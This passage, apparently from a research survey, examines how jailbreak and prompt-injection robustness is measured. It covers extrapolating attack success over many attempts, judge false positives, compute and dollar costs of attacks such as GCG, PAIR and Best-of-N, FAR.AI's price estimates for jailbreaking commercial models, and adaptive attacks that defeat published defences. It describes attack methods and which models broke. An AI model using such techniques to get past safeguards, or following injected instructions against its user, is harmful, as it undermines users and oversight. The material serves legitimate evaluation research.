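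The target may also be unreachable at any budget. If a share $\pi$ of requests has $p = 0$, the ASR levels off at $1-\pi$ however long the attacker continues. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case, but evaluators can't easily tell when to use it. A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of success per attempt will produce no successes in 100 attempts 99% of the time, so evaluators usually can't distinguish it from a request that never works.

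### A forecast that failed

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tried and then abandoned this kind of extrapolation for a different attack. Their target was SAGE, a published defence that instructs a model to assess whether a request is harmful before answering it. When they changed letters at random, 100 attempts broke 3% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B and none on Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 2 9B. They then made 100 attempts with a fixed prompt that presents the request as a programming task. A single attempt with this prompt worked less than 5% of the time on every model, but 100 attempts broke 67% of requests on Llama, 22% on Qwen and 15% on Gemma.

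The curves were still rising at 100 attempts, so the researchers fitted a Beta distribution to extrapolate them. They added a separate share for unbreakable requests, because every attempt had failed on many requests.

| Model | Measured at 100 attempts | Fitted curve at 100 | Fitted curve at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

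On all three models, the forecast for 1,000 attempts was lower than what 100 attempts had already achieved. Zhang and colleagues say this happened because a single Beta curve could not represent both the requests that worked on nearly every attempt and the long tail of requests that worked only rarely. They drew no conclusions about budgets above 100 attempts.

This falls short of refuting SABER, because Zhang and colleagues fitted their curve by a different statistical method and didn't start from the measured ASR, whereas SABER's best version does. Starting there would have removed the mismatch at 100 attempts by construction, without showing that the curve was right beyond 100. An evaluator who wants some assurance should hold back part of the data, as Feng and colleagues did, and check whether the first ten attempts predict the result at 100. A model that fails this check is no use, though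 passing it would not guarantee a good forecast at 10,000 attempts.

ASR@100 can be unreliable when successes are rare. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their Gemma test with a new random seed and on different hardware, the single-attempt rate hardly changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%, but ASR@100 fell from 15% to 8%. At these rates, 10,000 attempts produce only about 20 successes, and luck largely determines whether they fall on eight requests or fifteen.

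Average success rates also hide the resistant requests. On Llama 3.3 70B without a defence, the programming prompt succeeded on 61% of attempts, and the typical request that could be broken took one or two attempts. But all 100 attempts failed for eight of the 100 requests. If every request had had a 61% chance of being broken on each attempt, practically none would have resisted all 100.

For the same reason, the average number of attempts needed to succeed can be a poor measure of effort. If $p$ follows a Beta distribution with $\alpha$ of 1 or less, the average is infinite, because a few extremely resistant requests dominate it. Ten of the 12 distributions that Feng and colleagues fitted had $\alpha$ below 1. The median is still finite, and in the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example it is a little under 10,000 attempts.

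Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, report an average of 13.68 rounds for an attack that eventually succeeded on every request against 40 open models. An attack that takes 14 rounds on every request would have much the same average as one that takes two rounds on most and hundreds on a few. (Their rounds are also not comparable with attempts on a commercial service. Each consists of ten optimisation steps using the model's weights.)

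### What counts as a separate attempt

The formulas above assume that attempts are independent, so that each one gives the attacker a fresh chance. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their earlier data broke this assumption. They had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model set to choose the most likely next word every time. The 100 replies were in effect one reply, with small differences caused by numerical noise in the servers. Every reply looked normal, so reading them would not have revealed the mistake. The researchers fixed it by making the model's output random and rerunning all the tests.

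One simple recommended check is to count the distinct replies to each request and divide by the number of attempts. A value near 1 is reassuring. A low value can signal a problem, but it can also have an innocent cause, such as a filter that returns the same refusal whenever it blocks something.

With a filter, the benefit of more attempts depends heavily on what changes between them. When Zhang and colleagues put Llama Guard 3, a model that screens prompts, in front of Llama 3.1 8B, the fixed programming prompt got past it on every attempt for 10 requests, on no attempt for 86, and on some attempts for only 4. Repeating the prompt rarely helped because the filter's decision usually stayed the same. The random changes to letters produced 100 different prompts per request. Only 2.6% of those prompts got past the filter, compared with 13.2% of attempts with the fixed prompt, but at least one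 got through for 53 requests instead of 14.

The model could still refuse prompts that got past the filter. The varied prompts succeeded on 16 requests and the fixed prompt on 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the test shows that "100 attempts" can give an attacker anywhere from one real chance to 100, depending on the attack and the safeguard. Attempts are also not independent when attackers learn from each reply, since later attempts should be better than earlier ones.

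### False successes

Judges make mistakes, and repeated attempts multiply one kind of mistake. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in a thousand as harmful. If these errors are independent, the measured ASR after $N$ attempts is

$$1-0.999^N.$$

The chance that a perfectly safe model is wrongly scored as failing a request at least once is about 10% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000. At 1,000 attempts, the model would appear to fail on most requests, and its curve would look much like that of a model that attackers really can wear down. These scoring errors would also erase any plateau caused by unbreakable requests.

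The opposite mistake does less damage. If the judge misses a real success, the attacker will often get another on the same request.

The size of the problem depends on how often the attack really works. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a stronger judge on Qwen2.5 7B without a defence, the single-attempt success rate fell from 67% to 52%, but ASR@100 stayed at 98% because nearly every request had many real successes. They also tested the letter-changing attack on Gemma with a defence that paraphrases prompts, and scored the same 10,000 replies with two judges. One marked 1.9% as harmful, for an ASR@100 of 41%, while the other marked 18.2%, for an ASR@100 of 99%. The second judge was a classifier that tends to flag replies for repeating the harmful request, even if they don't help with it.

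Even the stricter judge counted many replies of little use to anyone as successes. When Zhang and colleagues graded the successes against SAGE for specific, usable content, the number of broken requests out of 100 fell from 67 to 24 on Llama 3.1 8B, from 22 to 8 on Qwen and from 15 to 1 on Gemma.

SABER doesn't solve this problem, because it forecasts the judge's verdicts. Feng and colleagues used the same judge for both the forecast and the true value, so a forecast could be accurate to within a point while both numbers were far too high. One attack against Llama had an ASR@1000 of 97.6% under one of their two judges and 88.0% under the other.

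Validating a judge for tests that allow many attempts takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the judge's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs to see it classify about 3,000 harmless replies without an error. Zhang and colleagues validated their judge against one person's labels on 100 replies, which is reasonable for comparing attacks but can't rule out an error rate that would make a test with 1,000 attempts unreliable.

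Checking the successes afterwards takes much less work. For each request, a person can read the replies marked harmful and stop at the first one that really is. With 100 requests, 1,000 attempts at each and a 0.1% false-positive rate, about 100 of the 100,000 replies would be false alarms. The person would read about 200 replies at most, counting the false alarms and one harmful reply per request.

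### Comparing attacks at equal budgets

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 published attacks the same limit of 100 calls to the target model per request, to avoid unequal comparisons like the earlier one between 392 tries and a single try. It counted every reply, including refusals, blocked replies and replies to any practice attempts made before the main attack.

The ranking of the attacks changed with the number of calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, an attack in which another language model writes and refines the prompts, beat Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Across five target models, Best-of-N averaged 81.3%, higher than six of the seven attacks that used a language model.

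Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1 mini. One of the trained attacks had a success rate of about 27% on a single attempt, compared with about 15% for random changes to letters. But the random changes overtook it at 15 attempts and reached 93% at 1,000, while the trained attack reached 75%. The researchers' fitted distributions suggest this happened because the trained attack had almost no chance on many requests, while the random changes had at least a small chance on most.

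Random attacks do not always end up the most successful. In a separate test with 20 calls per request, He and colleagues found that Best-of-N succeeded on only 7% of requests on GPT-5, compared with 50% for TAP. Some attacks also have only a fixed set of prompts. One uses eight templates, which succeeded on 91% of requests on average across the five models. Sending them again to a model with no randomness would produce the same replies, so the attack's curve stops at eight attempts.

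Counting calls to the target also leaves out work the attacker does elsewhere, such as having another model rewrite a prompt many times before sending it. He and colleagues report this work separately, and converting all the effort to computation or dollars raises other problems.

Research on attacks that copy image classifiers by querying them has the same difficulty as jailbreak research. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on these attacks and found that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with each other, because the attackers differed in what they knew and could do.

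### How many attempts an attacker gets

A robustness curve can forecast real attacks only if it assumes a realistic number of attempts. Researchers choose convenient round numbers, some of them enormous. Feng and colleagues needed 1.59 million attempts across 159 requests to establish the true values for one attack on one model. A real attacker probably cares about far fewer requests, but even 1,000 attempts at one of them might attract attention.

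He and colleagues point to the limits that commercial services impose, including usage quotas, rate limits, abuse detection and account suspension. Money also limits attackers. A rate limit mostly slows an attacker down, while a ban ends the attempts from that account. If a company bans accounts after 50 suspicious queries, an attacker who uses one account per request would succeed on about 17% of requests in the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example. With 20 accounts per request, the attacker would succeed on 37%. These figures assume that the company doesn't link the accounts or change its safeguards after the first few bans, and in practice it might do both.

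Another approach bases the attacker's query budget on what a legitimate user would need. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) propose this "matched-utility budget" for attackers who copy a language model by training another model on its answers. The defence they study deliberately makes the answers slightly worse to spoil the copy. Honest customers get the worse answers too and have to ask again when one is wrong, so an attacker should get at least as many queries as an honest customer would need for the same set of questions.

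Their test used 5,231 maths questions. If the weakened model answered each one correctly 70% of the time, an honest customer would need 1.43 queries per question on average, or about 7,500 in all. The real number is higher because the questions differ in difficulty and the hard ones take many more queries. The original evaluation of the defence allowed one query per question, and the defence seemed to work well. When Libon and colleagues allowed two and cleaned up repetitive text in the answers, the copy recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the three mildest of five settings. With the matched-utility budget, it also recovered nearly all of it at the stronger settings, although they estimated the results for that budget by interpolating between the budgets they had tested.

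The idea applies to jailbreaks only in part, because an honest user has no reason to keep making a plainly harmful request. But biologists and security researchers ask questions that resemble harmful ones, and they rephrase them when a filter blocks them by mistake. A company that bans people after three blocked questions would lose some of these customers. An attacker who can pass as one of them therefore gets at least as many retries as the company has to allow them. Companies could measure this minimum from their own logs, but not the maximum, which depends on how many accounts an attacker can open before someone notices.

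## Experiments that count compute and money

Testers can compare very different attacks by converting attempts into computation or dollars, but the results depend heavily on what they count.

### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This number doesn't depend on the hardware, unlike hours on a chip. When a model with $N$ parameters processes $L$ tokens (words or parts of words), it performs about

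$$2NL$$

operations. Working out how changes to a prompt would affect the answer takes about twice as many.

The experiment compared three attacks. JailBroken wraps the request in one of eight ready-made templates, chosen at random. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each failure. GCG adjusts a string of characters at the end of the request, trying 128 candidates at each step, and requires the target model's weights. The cost of each attack includes running the judge, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

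An attack gets at most ten steps per request and stops at its first success. For each limit on the number of steps, the researchers plot the share of requests broken against the average FLOPs used per request. Compute to 50% risk is the average FLOPs per request at the lowest limit where the attack breaks at least half of the requests. If ten steps aren't enough to break half, they record the value as infinite, but the result is actually censored, meaning that the test ended too early to give more than a lower bound on the effort.

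Including the judge's compute changes these figures a lot. With the average text lengths in the paper, a reply from an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4 trillion FLOPs (4 TFLOPs), and judging that reply takes about 32 TFLOPs. An attacker who reads the replies doesn't need the judge. One GCG step takes about seven times as much compute as one template attempt if the judge is included, but over 50 times as much if it isn't.

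The published totals also look too small. The formula gives about 36 TFLOPs for a single template attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model, yet the paper reports breaking half of the requests on one such model with 9.2 TFLOPs. Other entries also seem low by a factor of about four. Comparisons between attacks may therefore still be sound, but the absolute figures are doubtful.

### Training stages and model sizes

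Tulu 3 is an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a version from each stage of its training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table gives the TFLOPs needed to reach 50% risk on 200 harmful requests, with the attack success rate (ASR) after ten steps in brackets.

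| Version | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.2 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 59.3 (100%) |
| SFT | 52.4 (50%) | not reached (42%) | not reached (31%) |
| DPO | 40.9 (67%) | 79.9 (75%) | 521.2 (52%) |
| RLVR | 25.7 (90%) | 72.4 (79%) | 503.6 (54%) |

The model was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, and later training undid part of that protection. Attack success rate alone shows most of this, but success rate and compute sometimes give different results. Against the version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), PAIR broke more requests than the templates within ten steps, but the templates reached a 50% success rate with about half the compute. The better attack therefore depends on whether the attacker is short of attempts or computing power.

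PAIR's lead in ASR may not be real, however. The judge was given only the rewritten prompt and the reply, so it couldn't check whether the prompt still matched the attacker's goal. In one example that Ehghaghi and colleagues present as a success, PAIR turned a request about using a piracy site without getting caught into one about how to download open-source software, and the judge marked the harmless answer as unsafe.

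Models can also rank differently by compute than by ASR. Under the template attack, Qwen3-4B looks slightly safer by ASR, at 86% against 90% for the final version of Tulu 3, but reaching 50% took less compute on Qwen (21.2 TFLOPs) than on Tulu (25.7). Qwen complied sooner with many requests and resisted the rest for longer. A plot of success against attempts would probably show the same reversal, because each attempt with a given attack uses nearly the same compute on models of similar size. Compute is more useful for comparing different attacks.

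A larger model can also seem more robust partly because it takes more compute to run. Between the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the compute to 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG (from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs) but only 2.8-fold for the templates. The researchers conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute and poorly against those that need little. But by their formula, each GCG step takes about five times as much compute on the larger model, so only about a fourfold increase comes from needing more steps. The compute for a template attempt hardly changes with the target's size because the judge uses most of it.

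Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B harder to break with some attacks and easier with others. PAIR took 44.8 TFLOPs, up from 31.3, but GCG, which never reached 50% success on the original model, reached it on the retrained one at 189 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training didn't protect against GCG because it used prompts in natural language, which GCG's strings look nothing like. On the retrained model, the template attack needed the most compute for harassment, about five times as much as for cybercrime, which needed the least, so an average over all requests would overstate the effort a would-be hacker needs.

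These costs are too low to deter an attacker. Running GCG on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics chip (GPU). That is at most three minutes per request, or a few cents of rented computing. The study covered only open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and ten steps is very few for an optimisation attack. The study is therefore better evidence about how testers should compare attacks than about what it costs to break a commercial system.

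### The shape of the curve

Testers who want to extend a compute curve have to assume a shape for it. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fitted a saturating exponential to four kinds of attack. In its simplest form, success $S$ after spending compute $C$ is

$$S(C)=A\left(1-e^{-kC}\right).$$

$A$ is a ceiling that the attack never passes, and $k$ determines how quickly the attack approaches it. If the attack gets halfway to the ceiling with 100 TFLOPs, it gets three-quarters of the way with 200 and seven-eighths with 300.

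A ceiling on the success rate makes sense for some attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on a small open model and then tried them on Qwen3-8B, to imitate an attacker who can't see the target's weights. Success rose quickly and levelled off at about 15%, probably because further optimisation on the small model did little to make the strings work better on Qwen3-8B.

If the ceiling isn't real, assuming one will underestimate how often attackers succeed when they make more attempts. A saturating exponential drawn through the earlier Beta(0.1, 9.9) example at 10 and 100 attempts levels off at about 22%, but the true success rate reaches 37% after 1,000 attempts.

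Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used a curve with no ceiling below 100%. They studied classification tasks, where the attacker wants a model to give the wrong label. With $\rho$ for the success rate and $\kappa$ for the attack's compute, their relationship is

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\kappa^{a}.$$

The left side is the odds of success, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by $10^a$. If $a$ were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise a success rate of 1% to about 9%, and a success rate of 50% to about 91%. On this curve, the success rate approaches 100% as compute grows, whereas on a saturating exponential extra compute eventually stops helping. Both curves may fit the results of short tests equally well.

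### Limiting how strange a jailbreak looks

Two attacks with the same compute cost can differ in how easily a simple filter would catch them. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, therefore count FLOPs and also require the jailbreak to resemble natural text. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens. The perplexity of a stretch of eight tokens is

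$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7},$$

where $P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})$ is how often token $w_n$ follows the one before it. Rare pairs raise the perplexity. The limit is 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of ordinary text.

The filter blocked nearly all the prompts from GCG and from PRS, an attack that combines a template with a suffix found by random search. Boreiko and colleagues then changed both attacks to choose only token pairs that would pass. On ten open models, PRS then succeeded on 82% of requests on average, compared with 89% without the filter. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, an early account of the project, had reported that even the best adapted attacks struggled to exceed 40%. They later improved their adaptation of PRS after talking to its creators, although the two sets of tests may also differ in other ways.

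A stricter filter stops more attacks but blocks more honest users. When the limit let through only 95% of ordinary text, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. Even the lenient version rejected 69% of the test requests when they were translated into Finnish, because the filter was built from mostly English text.

The studies disagree about which attacks are most efficient. Wang and colleagues found that attacks that rewrite prompts in ordinary language usually needed less compute than optimisation. In the tests by Boreiko and colleagues, two optimisation attacks, PRS and GCG, did best, and PAIR's average success rate was only 13%. Their targets had a protective system prompt, and their judge checked replies against the original request, which would count against PAIR when its prompts drifted off the subject. PRS is also partly a template attack, so it doesn't belong only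 to the optimisation category. On Llama 2 7B without a filter, PRS used a median of about 34,000 TFLOPs per request, roughly 65 times the largest finite figure in the Tulu table. An attack that looks inefficient after ten steps may do very well with that much compute.

### FAR.AI's dollar estimates

Dollar figures are available for commercial models with their safeguards on. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in over 100 million ways, and the team tested 1,500 of these combinations, all as static attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

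Running every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the researchers screened the attacks separately for each model and domain. They first tested each attack on eight requests in a domain, and if it worked on at least four, they tested it on 24 new ones. If it worked on at least half of those, they ran it on all 72 requests in the domain and counted it as a universal jailbreak there if it succeeded on at least 75%. An attack with a true success rate of 75% passes the eight-request screen about 97% of the time, so this procedure probably missed few universal jailbreaks.

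| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-made attacks | Average spending per random jailbreak found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

Expertise helped more on the harder of the two models that were jailbroken. It made a universal jailbreak about 26 times as likely per attack on Google's Gemini, compared with 12 times on Grok. This is one expert's work on two models, but it suggests that the amount of trial and error that skill can replace varies between models. The expert tended to do better where random attacks also did better, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two methods' success rates across the ten combinations of these models and the five domains.

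Fable and Sol could still have many universal jailbreaks even though the experiment found none. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time. With over 100 million possible combinations, the result is compatible with about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

The researchers found no universal jailbreak in biology for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini. Filters probably explain much of this, since both services blocked at least 80% of the biology requests sent without a jailbreak before the model answered. But the automated judges missed a third of the successful biology answers in a comparison with human labels. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the judges also missed 27% in explosives, which would have capped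 every score there at 73%, yet the researchers found many universal jailbreaks in that area. Even so, the missed answers may make the two services look more robust in biology than they are.

### Why Grok has several prices

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $58 for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested" and $24 for cybersecurity. The technical paper gives quite different estimates for an attacker who wants one universal jailbreak.

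| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

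The announcement's $58 figure is the average cost per jailbreak in FAR.AI's random search on Grok, which found 63 jailbreaks for about $3,650. A jailbreak counted if it worked in at least one domain, and most of the 63 worked in only one. The announcement's claim that $58 buys an attack on every domain is therefore wrong, and no attack in the test was universal in biology. The $24 figure appears to be the same kind of average for cybersecurity alone.

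The paper's table comes from a model of an attacker who tests attacks one at a time and stops at the first universal jailbreak. The attacker tries each on eight requests, then runs the promising ones on 103, enough to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 85% fairly reliably. The estimated cost is

$$c\,(8+95s)\times\frac{V}{W}\times R.$$

Here $c$ is the average price of a query, $s$ the share of attacks that pass the screen, $V$ the number of attacks, and $W$ the expected number that pass both tests. An attacker who skips the screen pays much more, between $719 and $954 in the domains where attacks broke Grok.

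The factor $R$ discounts near-duplicate jailbreaks. The researchers measure the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring techniques that every attack uses. If two equally good jailbreaks use five techniques between them and share three, their overlap is 0.6. They then count as 1.25 separate jailbreaks instead of two, which raises the estimated cost by a factor of 1.6.

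This may explain why cybersecurity is the cheapest domain for jailbreaking Grok in the announcement but the most expensive of its broken domains in the paper. The search may have found many cyber jailbreaks that resembled one another or only just passed 75%. The discount is debatable, because an attacker who draws at random from a pool with 30 working jailbreaks will find one equally fast whether or not the 30 are alike. Similarity matters more when the company responds, since it might block all 30 with one fix.

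The $14,200 figure comes from a search that found no jailbreak, so $W$ was zero and the formula gave an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then set $W$ to 3, because a search with three expected successes finds none only 5% of the time. They conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists. But the formula estimates an average cost, and some attackers would spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed after spending a tenth of that.

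The bound is also the same for all 12 unbroken combinations of model and domain, although the price per query differs between models. It doesn't change if the attacker skips the screen, even though, by the formula, an attacker who could discard almost every attack after eight queries would pay roughly $1,100, while one who always makes 103 would pay $14,200. It seems safest to treat $14,200 as a sign that this search found nothing, and not as a measured minimum price. It can't be used to tell whether Fable or Sol is the harder target.

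Timm and colleagues say their dollar figures give outsiders a relative comparison of difficulty, not an absolute price, because the estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The comparison held when they varied how the attacker screens. The typical estimate ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini, but Grok was always cheaper.

### Running costs and development costs

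FAR.AI's estimates cover the queries an attacker buys. They leave out the expert's time and the work of collecting and adapting 67 techniques, writing the software that combines them, and building judges that can recognise a useful answer. Compute measures also leave out development work. Boreiko and colleagues count a ready-made jailbreak as zero FLOPs, however long its inventor worked on it.

An automated attack by the UK AI Security Institute used 660,000 queries and cost about $330 to run, but it took months of research to develop and relied on accounts that were exempt from bans.

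The relevant cost depends on the attacker. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 to develop and $300 to run. Someone who develops it and uses it once pays $100,300. If 1,000 people share the development cost, each pays $400, and someone who finds the finished program online pays $300. The running cost is a reasonable forecast of what people will pay to copy a published attack, if it still works, but it is little help in predicting when someone will invent a new one.

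Attackers may still have development work to do after a jailbreak is published. Timm and colleagues expected that companies had blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, so they rebuilt the underlying ideas in new forms. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the time needed to find some of the building blocks at about fifteen minutes with a search engine. Neither document reports how many hours the rest of the work took, so nobody can calculate a beginner's full cost from the $58 figure.

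### The defender's compute

Companies can also use more compute to defend a model, for instance by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. In many of their tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without any training against the attacks. The exceptions included requests where the rules left it debatable whether the model should help. The researchers also found attacks that made the models think less.

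A reply to that study, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) by Wu and colleagues, found that longer reasoning could also make smaller open models more robust, but that this benefit depends on hiding the reasoning. If the attacker can read it, longer reasoning gives the model more chances to write something harmful, and robustness falls. A forecaster therefore cannot simply subtract the compute used for reasoning from the attacker's compute.

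Timm and colleagues likewise expected more reasoning to make models harder to break, and ran most of them at or near their highest reasoning setting. If a service lets attackers choose a lower setting, it may be easier to break than the leaderboard suggests.

A company can also use compute earlier, to train a model on attacks. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. In their classification tasks, attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did on every model studied, although the trend suggested that larger models might eventually favour the defence.

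Researchers disagree about whether making attacks more expensive is a real improvement. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that it could protect a system as well as making attacks fail more often. Boreiko and colleagues call it a false sense of security. On Llama 2 7B, they compared their filter, which looks up token pairs in a table, with one that uses the language model itself to judge how natural a prompt is. The PRS attack succeeded on 62% of 50 requests against each filter, but it needed 4.5 times as much compute against the second.

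At 100 trillion operations a second, a plausible speed for a modern GPU, the time per request rises from about nine minutes to 39. A fourfold increase from so little time gives almost no protection, and a tester with a fixed budget could stop too early and mistake it for robustness. The case for defending a system by increasing the attacker's effort is stronger when the attack already takes a lot of compute or money, or when the extra work has to run on the company's own service, where the company can notice it.

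An attacker pays for one search, but a company that makes its model reason longer pays for it on every reply, including replies to harmless questions. An extra tenth of a cent per reply adds up to $1 million over a billion replies. Companies therefore have a strong reason to save expensive checks for suspicious requests, which gives attackers a reason to make their requests look ordinary.

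## Experiments that vary adaptivity, expertise and access

Two attackers who each make 100 attempts can pose different threats. One might paste in prompts from a forum, while the other reads each reply and uses it to write the next prompt. Several experiments compare attackers who differ in how they adapt, what they know or what they can see.

Much of this evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file, hoping that an AI agent will follow them against its user's wishes. Prompt injection is convenient for measuring effort because a program can usually check whether the attack worked, for example whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file. The findings may not fully apply to jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user and success is harder to judge.

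### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Researchers first ran into the problem with image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Standard attacks use the classifier's gradient to change an image step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, for instance by passing the image through a clean-up step that has no proper gradient. The attacks stalled, so the defences looked strong, but images that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues ran the clean-up step as usual, then calculated the gradient as if the step did nothing. With this and similar techniques, they completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other, while keeping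 the image changes within the limits set by each defence's developers.

Developers responded by testing against adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test, up from about a third in 2018. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all 13 defences they selected. Many developers had reused an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues' replacements were consistently simpler than the attacks in the original papers, but for each one someone had to work out which part of the defence to target. They concluded that nobody could automate this.

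Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models. The 12 defences they tested used four approaches: extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, filters, and checks meant to be hidden from attackers. In their main attack on AI agents, a language model proposes injections and revises them based on the target's responses, for up to 800 queries. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences.

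The table gives some of their results on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. PIGuard is a filter, and MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections.

| Target | Success of a static attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries, successful searches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
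| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |

MetaSecAlign's training cut the static attack's success rate against Llama to a seventh of what it had been. The adaptive search still broke almost as many scenarios as before, but it typically needed 37 queries instead of 14. The training therefore multiplied the attacker's effort by about 2.6, which neither success rate measures.

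The median has its own problem, because it leaves out the failures. The search broke only 49% of scenarios on GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard. The median over all scenarios is therefore a censored result, more than 800 queries, and not 82. (PIGuard also roughly halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed, from 74% to 39%, so some of its protection came from breaking the agent.)

A static score of zero is a poor guide to the adaptive score. The static attack failed in every scenario for 12 of the 32 combinations of model and defence that Nasr and colleagues tested. The adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 89% of scenarios for those same 12.

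Extending the static curve to more attempts wouldn't have predicted the adaptive attacker's success. Forecasts of ASR@N start from $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which depends on how the attacker produces the attempts. With a fixed list of attacks, $p$ describes only the attacks on the list, and the curve levels off once the attacker has tried them all and starts repeating them. An adaptive attacker writes later attempts in response to earlier ones, so $p$ changes along the way, and the static data don't show how far it can rise. Training on public attack lists widens the gap between static and adaptive results, because it lowers $p$ for the listed attacks and may barely change it for others.

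Even an adaptive attack can make a defence look stronger than it is if testers stop too early. Nasr and colleagues trained one attacker against Data Sentinel, a defence that checks incoming text with a secret key. At first, the attacker's proposals all failed. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked and then improved very quickly.

A defence can still give some protection under adaptive testing. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it, because current models are less likely to follow instructions in pictures. On one benchmark, fixed attacks against GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 75% of the time without the defence and never with it. The strongest adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time without it and 17.8% with it. On banking tasks from AgentDojo, where the attackers included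 seven human experts who worked for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000, the defence cut the success rate from 83.3% to 31.0%. The fixed attacks therefore correctly showed that the defence helped, but greatly overstated how much. The study excluded attackers who plant a picture of their own, against whom the defence does nothing.

### Human contestants

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

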